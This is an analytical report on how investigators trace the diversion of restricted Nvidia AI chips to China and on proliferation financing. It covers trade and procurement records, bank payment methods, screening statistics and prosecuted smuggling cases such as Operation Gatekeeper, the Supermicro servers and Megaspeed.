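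An earlier investigation shows how much work it can take to trace a single shipment. In *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner traced six shipments worth $642,060. Two of them, containing 8 and 16 A100s, went from Etron Vietnam Technologies to Elb International in Hong Kong. A trade association's listing connected the Vietnamese firm to the website of a Chinese electronics manufacturer, Suzhou Etron, and a press article identified Elb as Suzhou Etron's subsidiary. These links make it likely that the chips stayed within one corporate group, but they don't show who eventually used them.

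The evidence from Malaysia was weaker. A logistics company sent two consignments to Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, one of them labelled as a "GeForce" H100. Nvidia uses the GeForce name for gaming products and has never sold an H100 under it, so the label was wrong, either through carelessness or to disguise the goods. The logistics company appears to have been only the freight forwarder. The investigators could not identify the supplier, and all they found of the Chinese buyer was an address in Chengdu's high-tech zone. They suggested that the chips might have gone to a Huawei computing centre in the same district, but the shared location is far too little evidence for that.

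C4ADS's 50 shipments may include some of these six, as the routes and dates overlap, so nobody should add the two totals together.

Chinese purchasing records trace the chain from the buyer's end. Universities can name restricted chips openly because buying them is legal in mainland China, as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* explains. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives examples from contracts dated between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract that included four A100s. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor when C4ADS checked in June 2026. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s but had not yet awarded the contract, so its tender does not prove that it bought them.

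An awarded contract is better evidence because, according to *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), Chinese public buyers must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for Reuters. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and is on a US blacklist, bought two H200s from a little-known Chinese company for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000).

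By then the United States had begun to license some H200 sales to China, though it would normally refuse a license for sales to a blacklisted university. So the two chips could have been smuggled, or imported lawfully for another customer and resold. The records Baptista reviewed contained little about where the chips came from.

The same university also rented access to servers with H200s, A100s and A800s. Rented chips should not be counted as purchases, because several customers may use the same server and the contracts seldom disclose the server's location.

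| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customs entry naming a chip | The declared goods, sender and recipient | The true contents, the final user, any licence |
| Registry entry or shared website | A connection between two firms | Who ordered the shipment |
| Tender | What the buyer wanted | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | The chosen supplier and the price | Delivery, and how the chips entered China |
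| Rental contract | Access to a type of chip | The chips' owner and location |

Analysts can easily infer too much from a contract award. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply blacklisted organisations since 2022, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

### What open records miss

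Searches for restricted chips in trade data mostly catch people who describe their goods honestly. AI servers fall under the same customs heading as ordinary computers, so analysts have to search the written descriptions for model numbers. That search would have found Etron's A100s but missed the chips in Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors say were shipped as "adapters". An implausible declared value might still reveal such goods, unless the smuggler falsified that too.

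Free trade zones create another gap because goods can often pass through one without a full import declaration, so they may not appear in the host country's import data. The analyst may then have one record of a crate leaving Taiwan and another of a differently described crate reaching Hong Kong, with nothing to connect them.

The data are also expensive and patchy. C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers in 2021, and Arterburn and colleagues recommend comparing providers because their coverage differs. OODA Loop's account of C4ADS's work describes Chinese trade data as unreliable and short of detail about products and foreign recipients. Analysts can partly compensate by using the records of China's trading partners. That works for legal exports that both sides declare, but a diverted chip may not appear under its real name in either country's records.

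Front companies can close within months, sometimes before a data provider has published their shipments. WireScreen, which analyses Chinese corporate records, found that some suppliers of restricted chips to Tsinghua University were recently incorporated and had little business history. Investigators should save registry pages and websites as soon as they find them, in case they disappear. The Wire China had to use an archived copy of Fortune Global's site. A new firm with an old firm's phone number may be the same business under another name.

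Routes also change. In November 2026, after the new American licensing rules, Nvidia asked manufacturers to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). An alert built on C4ADS's data on shipments from 2023 to 2025 could stop triggering because smuggling had ended or because it had moved elsewhere.

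The sums visible in open records are far smaller than those in criminal cases. The universities' 56 chips cost about $30,000 each on average. At that price, C4ADS's $13.4 million of shipments would amount to roughly 440 chips, about as many as the 400 A100s in the Janford case alone. Fortune (2026) puts the alleged Supermicro scheme at $2.5 billion, nearly 190 times C4ADS's total. Even the $510 million in servers that the indictment explicitly places in China is 38 times that total.

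Trade data can reveal large purchases when the importer declares them. Thairath reports that customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, importing at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia chips. Those records cover deliveries to Southeast Asia, so finding out whether any chips later left the region requires other evidence. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the amount diverted.

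## Tracing the payments behind front companies

Trade records often end at a front company, which may have no money of its own. In that case, someone has to fund it before it can pay the supplier, so investigators who obtain its bank records may find the real buyer by tracing the transfer that funded the purchase.

Proliferation financing means raising or moving money to buy goods for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. Banks are better prepared to look for money laundering, in which criminals try to make illegal proceeds look legitimate. A weapons programme often gets its money legally from a government budget but hides who is spending it and on what. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, drew this distinction in its *Proliferation Financing Report* (2008).

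### Letters of credit and open accounts

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The buyer asks its bank to issue the letter, and a bank in the seller's country usually passes it on to the seller. The seller ships the goods and gives the documents to the banks, which pay if the documents match the terms of the letter. The buyer then reimburses its bank and receives the papers it needs to collect the goods.

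The documents required under a letter of credit normally include an invoice with the quantity and price, a transport document naming the ports and the recipient, an insurance certificate and a packing list. An investigator can compare them with the identity of whoever opened the letter. In 2003 Asher Karni, a dealer in South Africa, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps, high-speed switches that can help detonate a nuclear weapon, from a company in Massachusetts. The supplier shipped to South Africa, but the letter of credit came from the National Bank of Pakistan, where Karni's customer had opened it.

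Bank staff check paperwork rather than goods, and few could judge whether "electrical testing equipment" is part of a missile programme. A buyer can also put a front company between itself and the manufacturer by using two letters of credit. The buyer opens the first in favour of the front company, which uses it to obtain a second in favour of the manufacturer. The manufacturer's bank then deals only with the front company, which changes the shipping instructions once it has the documents.

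Firms that trust each other usually trade on open account instead. The seller ships the goods, sends the documents straight to the buyer and waits for an ordinary bank transfer. FATF cited an estimate that about 80 per cent of world trade used neither letters of credit nor the other main arrangement in which banks handle the documents.

| Bank | What it sees in an open-account transfer | What it sees with a letter of credit |
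|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank | Its customer, the payee, the amount, perhaps a short note | Also the terms of the order, the invoice and the shipping papers |
| Correspondent bank | The names of both parties and their banks, the amount | The payment between the banks, seldom the papers |
| Seller's bank | Its customer, the payer, the amount | Also the terms of the letter, and the papers if it checks them |

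A correspondent bank passes money between two banks that have no direct relationship, and relies on those banks to know their customers. Correspondents matter to American investigators because dollar payments between foreign companies often pass through them. *Study of Typologies of Financing of WMD Proliferation* (Jonathan Brewer, 2017) describes the case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman accused in American court papers of supplying Iran's missile programme. Between 2007 and 2013, his accounts at one Shanghai bank received about $6.9 million through correspondents that included Citibank and JP Morgan.

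Buyers can divide an order to try to keep any one bank from seeing all of it. One Pakistani network ordered a drone guidance system from a French firm with three employees. A company in Pakistan ordered 55 per cent of the system and paid by letter of credit, while a front company in the United Arab Emirates bought the rest in small orders. Both sets of payments went to the same French bank, which made the customs investigation much easier.

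### Third parties, cash and cryptocurrency

A buyer can also hide by getting somebody else to pay. In a Canadian case that FATF describes, a foreign research company wanted a sensor that could find defects in pipes but also had possible nuclear and military uses. The manufacturer refused to sell it because of export restrictions. The next day a Canadian company asked for the same sensor, and the manufacturer noticed that the Canadian company was copying the foreign buyer into its emails.

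Canada's financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses reports from banks, already had the names of suspects when it looked at the payments. It found that the foreign company had sent the Canadian one more than $100,000 over about two months, roughly the price of the sensor plus a commission. The Canadian company had then paid the manufacturer a deposit and, a month later, the balance. On their own, those last two transfers would have looked like a Canadian company buying equipment for itself.

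Li's Iranian customer paid through an exchange house outside Iran, so that American correspondent banks would not recognise the money as Iranian and block it. In other networks, linked companies avoid most transfers by keeping a running ledger of what they owe each other and settling the difference only occasionally.

Cash leaves even less for a bank to find. According to the Inspector General of Police, Tahir said Iran paid the roughly $3 million for Khan's used centrifuges in UAE dirhams. The money arrived in two briefcases and went to an apartment Khan used on visits to Dubai. If Tahir was telling the truth, no bank had to transfer money from Iran to Khan. A bank might have recorded a large withdrawal beforehand or deposits afterwards, but an analyst would have needed to know about the sale already to understand them.

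Cash was practical because Khan was selling used machines from Pakistan to a customer he dealt with directly. A manufacturer would be suspicious of a stranger who offered cash for a machine tool. For Libya's much larger order, Khan's network had to pay ordinary companies, and IAEA inspectors later used payment documents to check what Libya had told them. Bank records may therefore show what a network paid its suppliers even when they don't show what the customer paid the network.

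Brewer found no cases involving cryptocurrency, but FATF's later *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) lists it among the four main methods of evasion that governments reported. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars from cryptocurrency companies, including $1.5 billion from the exchange ByBit in February 2025. Those thefts raised money for its weapons programme, but they don't show that manufacturers accept cryptocurrency for parts. North Korea may still have to convert it into ordinary money through a dealer or exchange.

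Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer. Investigators can follow the money from one numbered account to the next, but they need an exchange or an informant to tell them who controls an account. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed collecting identifying information on smaller cross-border transfers, including cryptocurrency, but has withdrawn the plan after six years, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

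### A pizzeria and two Iranian universities

In 1998 the owner of a pizzeria in Halmstad, Sweden, heard from a cousin in Iran who wanted a thyratron, a gas-filled switch for high-voltage pulses. The model the cousin wanted needed an export licence. Brewer reconstructed the deal with help from the Swedish authorities.

1. The pizzeria owner ordered the thyratron from a British company, which obtained it from the United States. He said it was for a degree project at a Swedish university and forged a statement to that effect.
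2. It reached Sweden on 11 June 1998. He repackaged it and sent it to Amir Kabir University in Tehran, with an invoice in the pizzeria's name.
3. On 23 September he received payment from a person in Ontario, Canada, through Deutsche Bank.
4. He then ordered a second thyratron. On 18 May 1999 a different Tehran university paid him for it through Chase Manhattan Bank in New York.
5. The second thyratron arrived in late May. He sent it on towards Iran, but Swedish customs seized it at Stockholm's Arlanda airport.

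The owner's bank had little reason to question the first payment, because money from a person in Canada could have been a gift from a relative. The transfer from an Iranian university was stranger, but the bank didn't know that its customer was exporting electronics.

The same records became much more useful once customs officers had a suspect. They led the officers to the person in Ontario and the second university. They also showed that the owner had made three payments of his own, two to an account at Iran's Bank Melli and one to an account in Hamburg. The payments totaled 22,500 kronor, about the price of one thyratron, and the Swedish authorities speculated that they were kickbacks.

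### Grading the warning signs

FATF's 2008 report lists 20 indicators of possible proliferation financing. They include a freight forwarder named as the final destination, a customer whose orders don't fit its business, and a payment from someone not named in the letter of credit. FATF warned banks not to use the list for automated screening and said that no single financial pattern was unique to proliferation. It also acknowledged that investigators found the telling features of its cases afterwards, and that banks would have had no meaningful basis for reporting them at the time.

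Brewer compared the list of 20 indicators with 60 cases from court records, UN reports, the press, governments and banks. He graded each indicator by how strongly it suggested proliferation financing in particular, and added 12 of his own.

| Brewer's grade | From FATF's list | Added by Brewer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 3 | A party in a country of proliferation concern; a forwarder or bank as the final recipient; cash for industrial goods |
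| Moderate | 7 | 9 | A shell company; a small trading firm; a personal account used to buy industrial goods |
| Weak | 6 | 0 | A declared value too low for the shipping cost; papers that disagree; transfers with no apparent purpose |

These grades indicate which signs recur in known cases. Brewer had no comparison group of honest payments, so he could not measure how often each sign appears in ordinary trade. He noted that most of the ten high-graded signs could also occur in normal trade, although he thought cash payments for industrial goods were rare there. Because he chose his cases largely by country, the sign "a country of proliferation concern" was almost certain to get a high grade. Some cases may have been attempts to evade sanctions for ordinary business, with no weapons involved.

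Letters of credit or similar arrangements figured in more than half of FATF's cases but only a small minority of Brewer's. He thought the difference might reflect a real change in methods, gaps in his data or the declining use of letters of credit. If buyers have moved to open accounts, banks now have fewer documents to check for problems.

Governments have made slow progress even in enforcing UN sanctions against listed people and companies, which is simpler than finding unlisted front companies. In its 2025 report, FATF rated only 16 per cent of 194 assessed countries as highly or substantially effective at enforcing these sanctions. The figure was 45 per cent for FATF members and 10 per cent for the rest. A country with a good rating can still miss an unlisted front company.

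### Why screening every payment works badly

The rarity of illicit payments creates a problem that better indicators only partly solve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 100 are for a covert programme. Its software catches 90 per cent of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones:

true alerts = 0.9 × 100 = 90

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000.

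Only about one alert in 1,100 is correct. If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. For half of the alerts to be correct, the bank would have to flag only about one in 110,000 innocent payments.

Now suppose customs has identified one front company, and the bank runs the same software on 2,000 payments by its owners, customers and suppliers. If 50 of these are illicit, the software produces 45 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so roughly 70 per cent are correct. This share is higher than before because the investigators have given the software far fewer payments to search.

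Brewer suggests that banks look for several indicators together and weight some more heavily than others. As with combinations of goods, this helps less when the indicators tend to occur together anyway, as they do in many honest trading companies in Dubai.

In one Canadian case, the lead began with a newspaper report that American prosecutors had charged two Canadian men with sending equipment to Iran. Canadian banks then filed reports on the men, which mentioned the press coverage. The authorities connected the men with three more companies and found transfers from the United Arab Emirates. They also found a credit card payment of $230.50 to an equipment supplier in Arizona, which nobody would have picked out without knowing the cardholder's name.

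Banks sometimes provide the first lead. In December 2008 a Swedish bank reported a deposit from Iran worth a billion kronor in the account of Aram, a small trading company. Over about three financial years Aram moved some 11.7 billion kronor, or $1.3 billion, while reporting sales of less than a million kronor. It was sending money abroad for Iranian businesses, and the Swedish authorities strongly suspected that some of the payments were for proliferation. The bank could spot Aram because the sums were far too large for a company of its size, a signal that is missing when a front company buys one machine at a plausible price.

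FATF notes that governments rely on banks' reports to start investigations into proliferation financing and sanctions evasion. Some of those reports must begin with a name on a sanctions list, in which case the lead came from the government. The published cases and the arithmetic suggest that payment data are better for expanding a lead than for finding one.

### Bank reports on AI chips

Buying restricted AI chips is proliferation financing only if the chips are for a weapons programme, but chip smugglers can pay in the same ways as weapons proliferators. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a customer is using them to evade export controls.

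In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark reports of suspected evasion of export controls with the key term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT". An earlier term already covered evasion involving Russia. Investigators can search for the label to find these reports among all the others that banks file. They can then ask the bank for its supporting records, which it must keep for five years.

The accompanying guidance, FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), names AI chips and graphics processors among the technologies that deserve scrutiny. Its warning signs include:

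- open-account payments through known transshipment countries;
- a last-minute change in the route of a payment;
- a customer who pays far more than the market price;
- a letter of credit under which the goods go to the issuing bank instead of the end user.

A bank can see a change of route for itself, but it can't notice an inflated price unless it knows what the customer bought. In an open-account transfer, the only clue may be a payment note written by the customer, and someone who labels AI servers as "adapters" on a customs form can do the same in the note.

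According to FinCEN, BIS uses these reports in its investigations and gives priority to cases about advanced semiconductors. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, predicted that the key term would lead to more investigations and more blacklisted companies. FATF (2025) recommends detailed alerts to banks as good practice. Neither the prediction nor the recommendation shows how many chip smugglers the reports have caught.

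Prosecutors in the chip cases use payments mainly as evidence of who the real buyer was. In the ALX and Gatekeeper cases, for example, they point to money from China. Such payments don't show which servers they were for or whether the servers arrived, so prosecutors still need invoices, serial numbers or witnesses.

The payments can also support separate charges. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged under export-control, smuggling and money-laundering laws. American officials can treat payments for an unlawful export as money laundering even when the money came from a legal source. Brewer points out that this makes proliferation financing hard to count, because the statistics record it as money laundering.

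It is unclear whether any of the chip cases began with a bank report. American law bars banks from telling customers that they have filed one, and officials also keep the reports confidential. Prosecutors could therefore describe a defendant's transfers in detail without revealing that a bank had first flagged them.

Investigators have lost one way of finding out who owns an American front company. In August 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring US companies to report their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A company's bank should still have identified the owners when it opened the account, but investigators have to know which bank to ask.

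## Investigations of AI chip diversion through third countries

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The charging documents describe routes, payments and private messages in detail but rarely identify the first lead, which prosecutors seldom need to reveal to win a case. Most of what the documents describe is still alleged. A guilty plea establishes what one defendant did, but the others can still contest their own part.

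### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The department announced the case in December, about 14 months after the first shipments.

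By then agents had also arrested Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that they conspired, independently of Hsu, with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company. Hsu entered his plea seven weeks before the first of these arrests, so he could have helped agents find Yuan and Gong, but the department does not say that he did.

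In the scheme alleged against Gong, straw purchasers told sellers that the chips were for customers in America or in countries where exports needed no licence. The chips went to several American warehouses, where Gong's workers relabelled them "SANDKYAN" before they were shipped towards Hong Kong and mainland China. American agents can search a warehouse or detain a shipment in the United States without asking another government, which may be why this case produced a large seizure.

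The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips. This is separate from the more than $50 million that Hsu and Hao Global received from China. The seizure equals about 31 per cent of Hsu's $160 million, but that isn't a reliable estimate of the share of goods that agents stopped, because the $160 million includes failed attempts and some of the seized chips may have belonged to Gong and Yuan's alleged scheme. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s that reached China through Hao Global. At about $25,000 each, they would be worth $44 million.

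The department does not say what first drew attention to any of the three men. Bank records showed where Hsu's money came from. After the authorities detained some equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed inventing a story to get it released. The charges describe those discussions, so agents must have obtained messages, recordings or the help of someone who took part. When the department announced the case, Yuan and Gong were in custody awaiting further proceedings, and Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

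### The Supermicro servers

In the largest case, the alleged organisers worked for the server manufacturer, Supermicro. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. Police arrested Liaw and Sun in California in March 2026, and Chang remains at large.

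The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route:

1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan.
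3. Company-1 took delivery elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved 80,000 chips. At the average price this implies, about 16,000 chips went to China in those roughly three weeks, or fewer if most were the more expensive B200s.

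It is less clear where the rest ended up. The indictment says that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

Both Supermicro and the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's stock. Supermicro's count in August 2025 allegedly included dummy machines, some of which the conspirators put out again for the government's inspection. A recording that EconoTimes dates to 18 December 2025, the day before the government's visit, allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun is also said to have answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

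The Justice Department says surveillance cameras filmed this but does not say whose they were or when investigators obtained the footage. If agents already had access to the cameras, they could have watched the suspects incriminate themselves. If they obtained the footage later, the dummies may have fooled the inspectors on the day of the inspection.

The first lead is not public. BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, as Epoch AI points out, so someone in government was suspicious early. Most of the published evidence comes from the conspirators, including encrypted messages about quantities, destinations in China and how to deceive the compliance team. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).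 His plea agreement requires him to testify if asked. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

According to the indictment, the conspiracy began around October 2023. Company-1's purchases began in 2024, between 15 and 27 months before the arrests.

Journalists have reported names that prosecutors withheld. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), cites anonymous sources who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI programme, and said Alibaba was one of several end customers. Quartz notes that American authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

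### The Florida front company and a refused order

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li created the property company Janford Realtor in Tampa, Florida, as a front. The company allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

Law enforcement then disrupted two more attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. If each supercomputer held eight chips, which is a common number, the two attempts covered 130 chips. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so

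share of computing power stopped = 130 ÷ (130 + 126) ≈ 51 per cent,

where 126 is the H100-equivalent of the 400 older chips that got through. By number of chips, the share is only 25 per cent.

The interruptions suggest that investigators learned of the scheme while it was still running, but Gerut doesn't say how they learned of it or what the 400 chips were worth. The charges were public by May 2026, at most 19 months after the first shipment. In December 2026 EconoTimes still described Janford's role as an allegation. It also reported guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling excluding key evidence among the five American cases it reviewed, but didn't say which cases they belonged to.

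A supplier stopped another alleged scheme before anything shipped. Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English allegedly began working together in May 2023 and coordinated through a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". That October, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for $170 million. The seller's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and an attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed. According to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the men targeted a Californian hardware company and planned to route the servers through Thailand.

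According to court records, Zheng told Kelly in March 2024 to remove every reference to China from a sales pitch. Zheng added that since they had only talked about it, "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Prosecutors have included screenshots of the exchange in their case. Zheng was arrested in March 2026, 29 months after the first failed order, and the other two men surrendered three days later. Gerut doesn't say whether the seller had reported the order to the government or investigators found it in the messages.

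### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three men with fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. The charges, brought in February 2025, concern servers bought in 2024, so the case became public no more than 14 months after the first purchase.

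Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* explains that two of the men, Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, allegedly deceived Dell and Supermicro by promising that the servers would not go to unauthorised third parties. The prosecution values that part of the case at $250 million and the whole at more than $390 million. Because the charge is fraud against the sellers, prosecutors have to show that the men lied about the servers' users, but not that any servers reached China.

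Investigators traced the servers only as far as Malaysia. Fortune (2025) quotes K. Shanmugam, a Singapore government minister, as saying in March that officials did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed there or gone "somewhere else". Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for help. Malaysia opened its own inquiry but had not confirmed any onward shipment to China, according to IntelliNews' *Singapore’s chip fraud scandal has global repercussions*. Press reports named the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as the destination, but the fraud charges do not include that claim.

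IntelliNews also refers to the servers as "seized", which is hard to reconcile with the minister's account. Tom's Hardware reports only that officers took documents and electronic records.

For this case, Epoch AI lists about 10,000 H100s for the $250 million part, under the name Aperia, and about 5,600 for a further $140 million, under the third defendant, Li Ming. Both figures work out at exactly $25,000 per chip, so Epoch AI appears to have calculated the counts from the dollar amounts. The counts would be wrong if the servers held other chips or if the sums also covered networking equipment.

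The useful evidence probably came from the sellers' files, which contained the buyers' promises, and from records seized in the raids. It isn't clear from the charges what led the police to the men. In March 2025 the court set bail at S$600,000 to S$1 million for each man and required electronic tagging for Li.

Singapore was also a declared destination in the ALX case, where the officials' evidence included the failed end-use check. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 1,600 H100s.

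### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Thairath reports that 7Road sold the unit to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation, Megaspeed, then led by Alice Huang, committed in 2024 to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors over the following year.

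Bloomberg published a more precise finding that December. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, more than half of them from the recent Blackwell series. Nvidia had catalogued machines equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports.

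Those 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion at the average price in the customs data. Epoch AI estimates that they equal roughly 111,000 H100s in computing power, assuming four-fifths were B200s. It also allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

That allowance is reasonable, because the gap could have several causes. Some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's staff made their count, which the dates on the customs entries would show. Others may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Megaspeed should then have warehouse receipts or a lease. Megaspeed may have sold some to a lawful buyer, who would have an invoice and the machines. Nvidia also converted its figure from servers and racks, which could introduce a small error, though hardly one of 50,000. The boxes that Megaspeed reportedly did not want Nvidia's staff to examine could explain some of the gap, depending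 on what was in them.

The companies' replies in December 2025 did not explain the gap. MEXC reports that an Nvidia spokesperson said the company had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. Megaspeed said it followed all applicable rules, including US export controls. Ownership has little bearing on where the missing chips were. The fact that Megaspeed had Chinese customers is weak evidence of diversion, because it leased computing power in Southeast Asia to Alibaba, and such rentals were generally lawful then.

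American officials say they suspected Megaspeed before the press did. In their joint statement of November 2026, the two departments say Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its own monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments issued this chronology during a scandal, when they had an interest in showing they had acted early. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, four months before the *New York Times* article, which supports at least part of the chronology. The departments didn't disclose in the statement what kind of activity raised the suspicion or how many chips the agents found.

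Singapore's police found no offence by Alice Huang but warned her and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue.

On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors alleged a connection between Megaspeed and the Supermicro scheme. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a new defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Shao allegedly used his companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

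Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a story produced with AI tools, gives the order of events in the indictment. Supermicro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, a date its own statement supports. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

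If this is right, Supermicro's compliance staff identified a customer they could not trust, and a company co-founder then helped that customer order under another name. Checks on the Japanese company's paperwork would probably not have revealed the arrangement.

The indictment does not account for the 50,000 missing chips. A thousand servers would usually hold about 8,000 chips, and because the orders went through other companies, the servers might never have appeared among Megaspeed's imports. Press reports had named Nvidia and a server maker called Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers, and Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as different firms. The new charges make diversion a likelier explanation for at least part of the gap, but an analyst can't subtract the chips in the Supermicro servers from the 50,000, or safely assume that none of them are among the missing chips.

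Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business". The indictment doesn't name Alice Huang, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that she is its "Owner-1", according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Shao is a fugitive. Supermicro, also uncharged, blamed "three rogue individuals". Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations.

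Journalists combined customs records with a supplier's inspection to produce the public evidence of a shortfall. The evidence for the alleged link to China came from the defendants' private messages. Both sets of evidence were needed because the shortfall doesn't show where the chips went and the messages don't account for the imports.

### The chip cases beside Khan's

In the table, the delay is the time from the first known shipment or purchase to public exposure. The number of people includes only those whom police or prosecutors have named, so it is a minimum.

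| Case | Hub | Goods | People | Main known sources | Delay | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's sales to Libya | Dubai | Parts for 10,000 centrifuges | Khan and seven associates | Spies, surveillance, recorded conversations | About 7 years; 14 months for the bulk order | 22 per cent of casings ordered |
| Gatekeeper | US warehouses, Hong Kong | H100s and H200s | Three | Bank records, detained goods, conversations | 14 months | Over $50 million seized; share unclear |
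| Supermicro | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | About 80,000 chips | Four | Messages, camera footage, a guilty plea | 15 to 27 months | No seizure reported |
| Florida | Thailand, Malaysia | 400 A100s, plus about 130 newer chips | Four | Not disclosed | At most 19 months | About half of computing power |
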